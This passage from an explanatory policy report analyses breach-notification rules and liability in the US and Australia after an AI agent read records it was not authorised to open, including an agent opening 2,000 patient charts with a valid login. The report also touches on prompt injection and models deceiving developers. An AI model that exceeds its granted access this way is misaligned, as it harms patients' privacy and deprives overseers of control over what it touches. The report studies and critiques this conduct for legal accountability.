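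The hospital could try to avoid notifying patients by showing that the risk was low. It would need the developer's logs to establish what the agent read, and a credible assurance that the developer had deleted its copies. This argument would be difficult to make if there were proof that the agent had read the charts.

US criminal law has the same gap as Australia's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by opening files they are permitted to access, even for an improper purpose. So the Act probably wouldn't cover a hospital's billing agent that opened 2,000 charts with a valid login, even if someone had intended it to open them.

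### Other American rules, and what they leave out

In January 2025 the US health department proposed an update to HIPAA's security rule. Hospitals would have to encrypt patient data, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep an inventory of their technology. Contractors would have to tell hospitals within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. The department's agenda set May 2026 as the target for a final rule. Organisations would have 240 days after publication to comply, so even a rule issued that month would not yet bind hospitals in early December. A second proof of identity might have stopped the attackers at Change Healthcare, but it would not have stopped an agent that needed no login.

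Congress has apparently not passed any of the AI safety bills put before it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. The draft would override some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

States have acted sooner, mostly on treatment and insurance. California requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed it. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills. Another California law, like the WISeR pilot, lets only clinicians refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas requires providers to disclose when they use AI in treatment. None of these laws would limit which charts a billing agent may open.

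Federal medical-device law leaves out the same software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including software that handles claims, billing information and appointment schedules. It reasoned that a faulty calendar does not injure patients the way a faulty pacemaker does. Congress was thinking of programs that store and display such information, and hospitals could not buy agents that read charts and send them elsewhere until much later. The exclusion may not cover software that ranks referrals by medical urgency, because ranking them is closer to a clinical decision.

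### OpenAI's delay against these rules

OpenAI notified Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting the breach. The comparison below uses that interval, though probably none of the rules in it applied.

| Rule | Time limit | OpenAI's 29 days | Why the rule probably did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Privacy Act | 30 days to assess, then notice as soon as practicable | One day inside the assessment period | No personal information known to be involved; OpenAI did not hold the data |
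| My Health Records Act | As soon as practicable | Probably too slow | The portal is outside the system |
| HIPAA, contractor to hospital | No unreasonable delay; at most 60 days | Within the outer limit | No American patient data and no contract |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days | 14 days late | Covers a narrow set of severe incidents |
| Australia's planned standards | "Rapid" notice | Unknown | Not yet law |

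California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that raise such risks. Reading files on a statistics server would not ordinarily qualify. Developers would also report to the state, not to the organisation whose system the agent had entered.

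HIPAA's outer limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 11 October, a month longer than it did. The limit made some sense when notices were mainly meant to help patients protect themselves after investigators had worked out whose data had been taken. It works badly when an AI agent causes the breach, because the system's owner needs to fix the weakness before another agent finds it.

Most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that time. HIPAA's reasonable diligence test is more useful here because OpenAI had the agent's activity in its own records from 19 June, and a regulator applying the test could ask why nobody had checked them.

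### Who should be liable?

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The government can fine hospitals and contractors, but a patient has to rely on state law, usually by claiming negligence. American federal courts also require a concrete injury, so a patient may receive nothing if an agent opened their chart but did nothing with it. No American court appears to have ruled on a hospital's AI agent, so lawyers have to reason from cases about older software.

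Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who discussed guardrails on KFF's podcast, reviewed such cases with Neel Guha in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They found claims over faulty software for managing care, doctors' reliance on software, and software inside devices. Patients often struggle with these claims because they must identify a specific defect, which is even harder with an AI model whose workings nobody can fully explain.

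Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge a tool by how likely it is to err, whether someone would catch the error, how badly it could hurt a patient, and whether the patient could win compensation. The cases they studied concern physical injury, but the harm from a billing agent is more likely to be a loss of privacy or a delay in treatment. A billing agent would therefore seem low-risk on this test because it rarely injures anyone.

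The case for holding the developer liable is strongest when an agent gets past a limit that nobody authorised it to cross. The developer trained the model and may be the only party able to find out whether training rewarded such behaviour. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Courts would then not need to establish intent. Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supporting punitive damages for near misses that could have become disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil is concerned with much greater disasters than a breach of hospital records, but the argument fits an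 incident whose harm was small partly by luck.

Developers can argue that they do not control what a hospital connects to a general-purpose model. That is a good defence when the hospital has copied a clerk's account and given it to an agent, but not when the developer runs the agent itself. Governments elsewhere are starting to test developers' responsibility. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and according to Bloomberg the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

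The vendor that turns a model into a hospital product decides which tools the agent has, what it logs and whether anyone can stop it. The vendor is often better placed than the hospital to prevent prompt injection, and it can spread the cost of precautions over many customers. But vendors' contracts often limit their liability. Mello and Guha urge hospitals to negotiate these limits, for example by asking a vendor to cover losses its product causes and to carry enough insurance. A large hospital system can probably get such terms, but a rural hospital with only one interested vendor may have to accept the terms it is offered.

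Patients will usually hold the hospital responsible first, because it collected their records, chose the agent and granted the access. It also already has duties under HIPAA. It probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning would be easy to apply to a scheduling agent. One objection to holding the hospital liable is that a small hospital can't inspect a model or reproduce a developer's tests. Keeping it answerable to the patient but giving it a right to recover the money from whoever caused the failure would partly address that objection.

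The case for liability over an administrative agent is weakest for clinicians, who rarely choose a billing agent, set its permissions or see its logs. A doctor who signs a prior authorization request without reading it may deserve some blame for a false statement, and the prospect of liability encourages careful checking. But if a hospital asks a nurse to approve 200 requests an hour, blaming the nurse for the one that goes wrong shifts the liability without reducing the risk.
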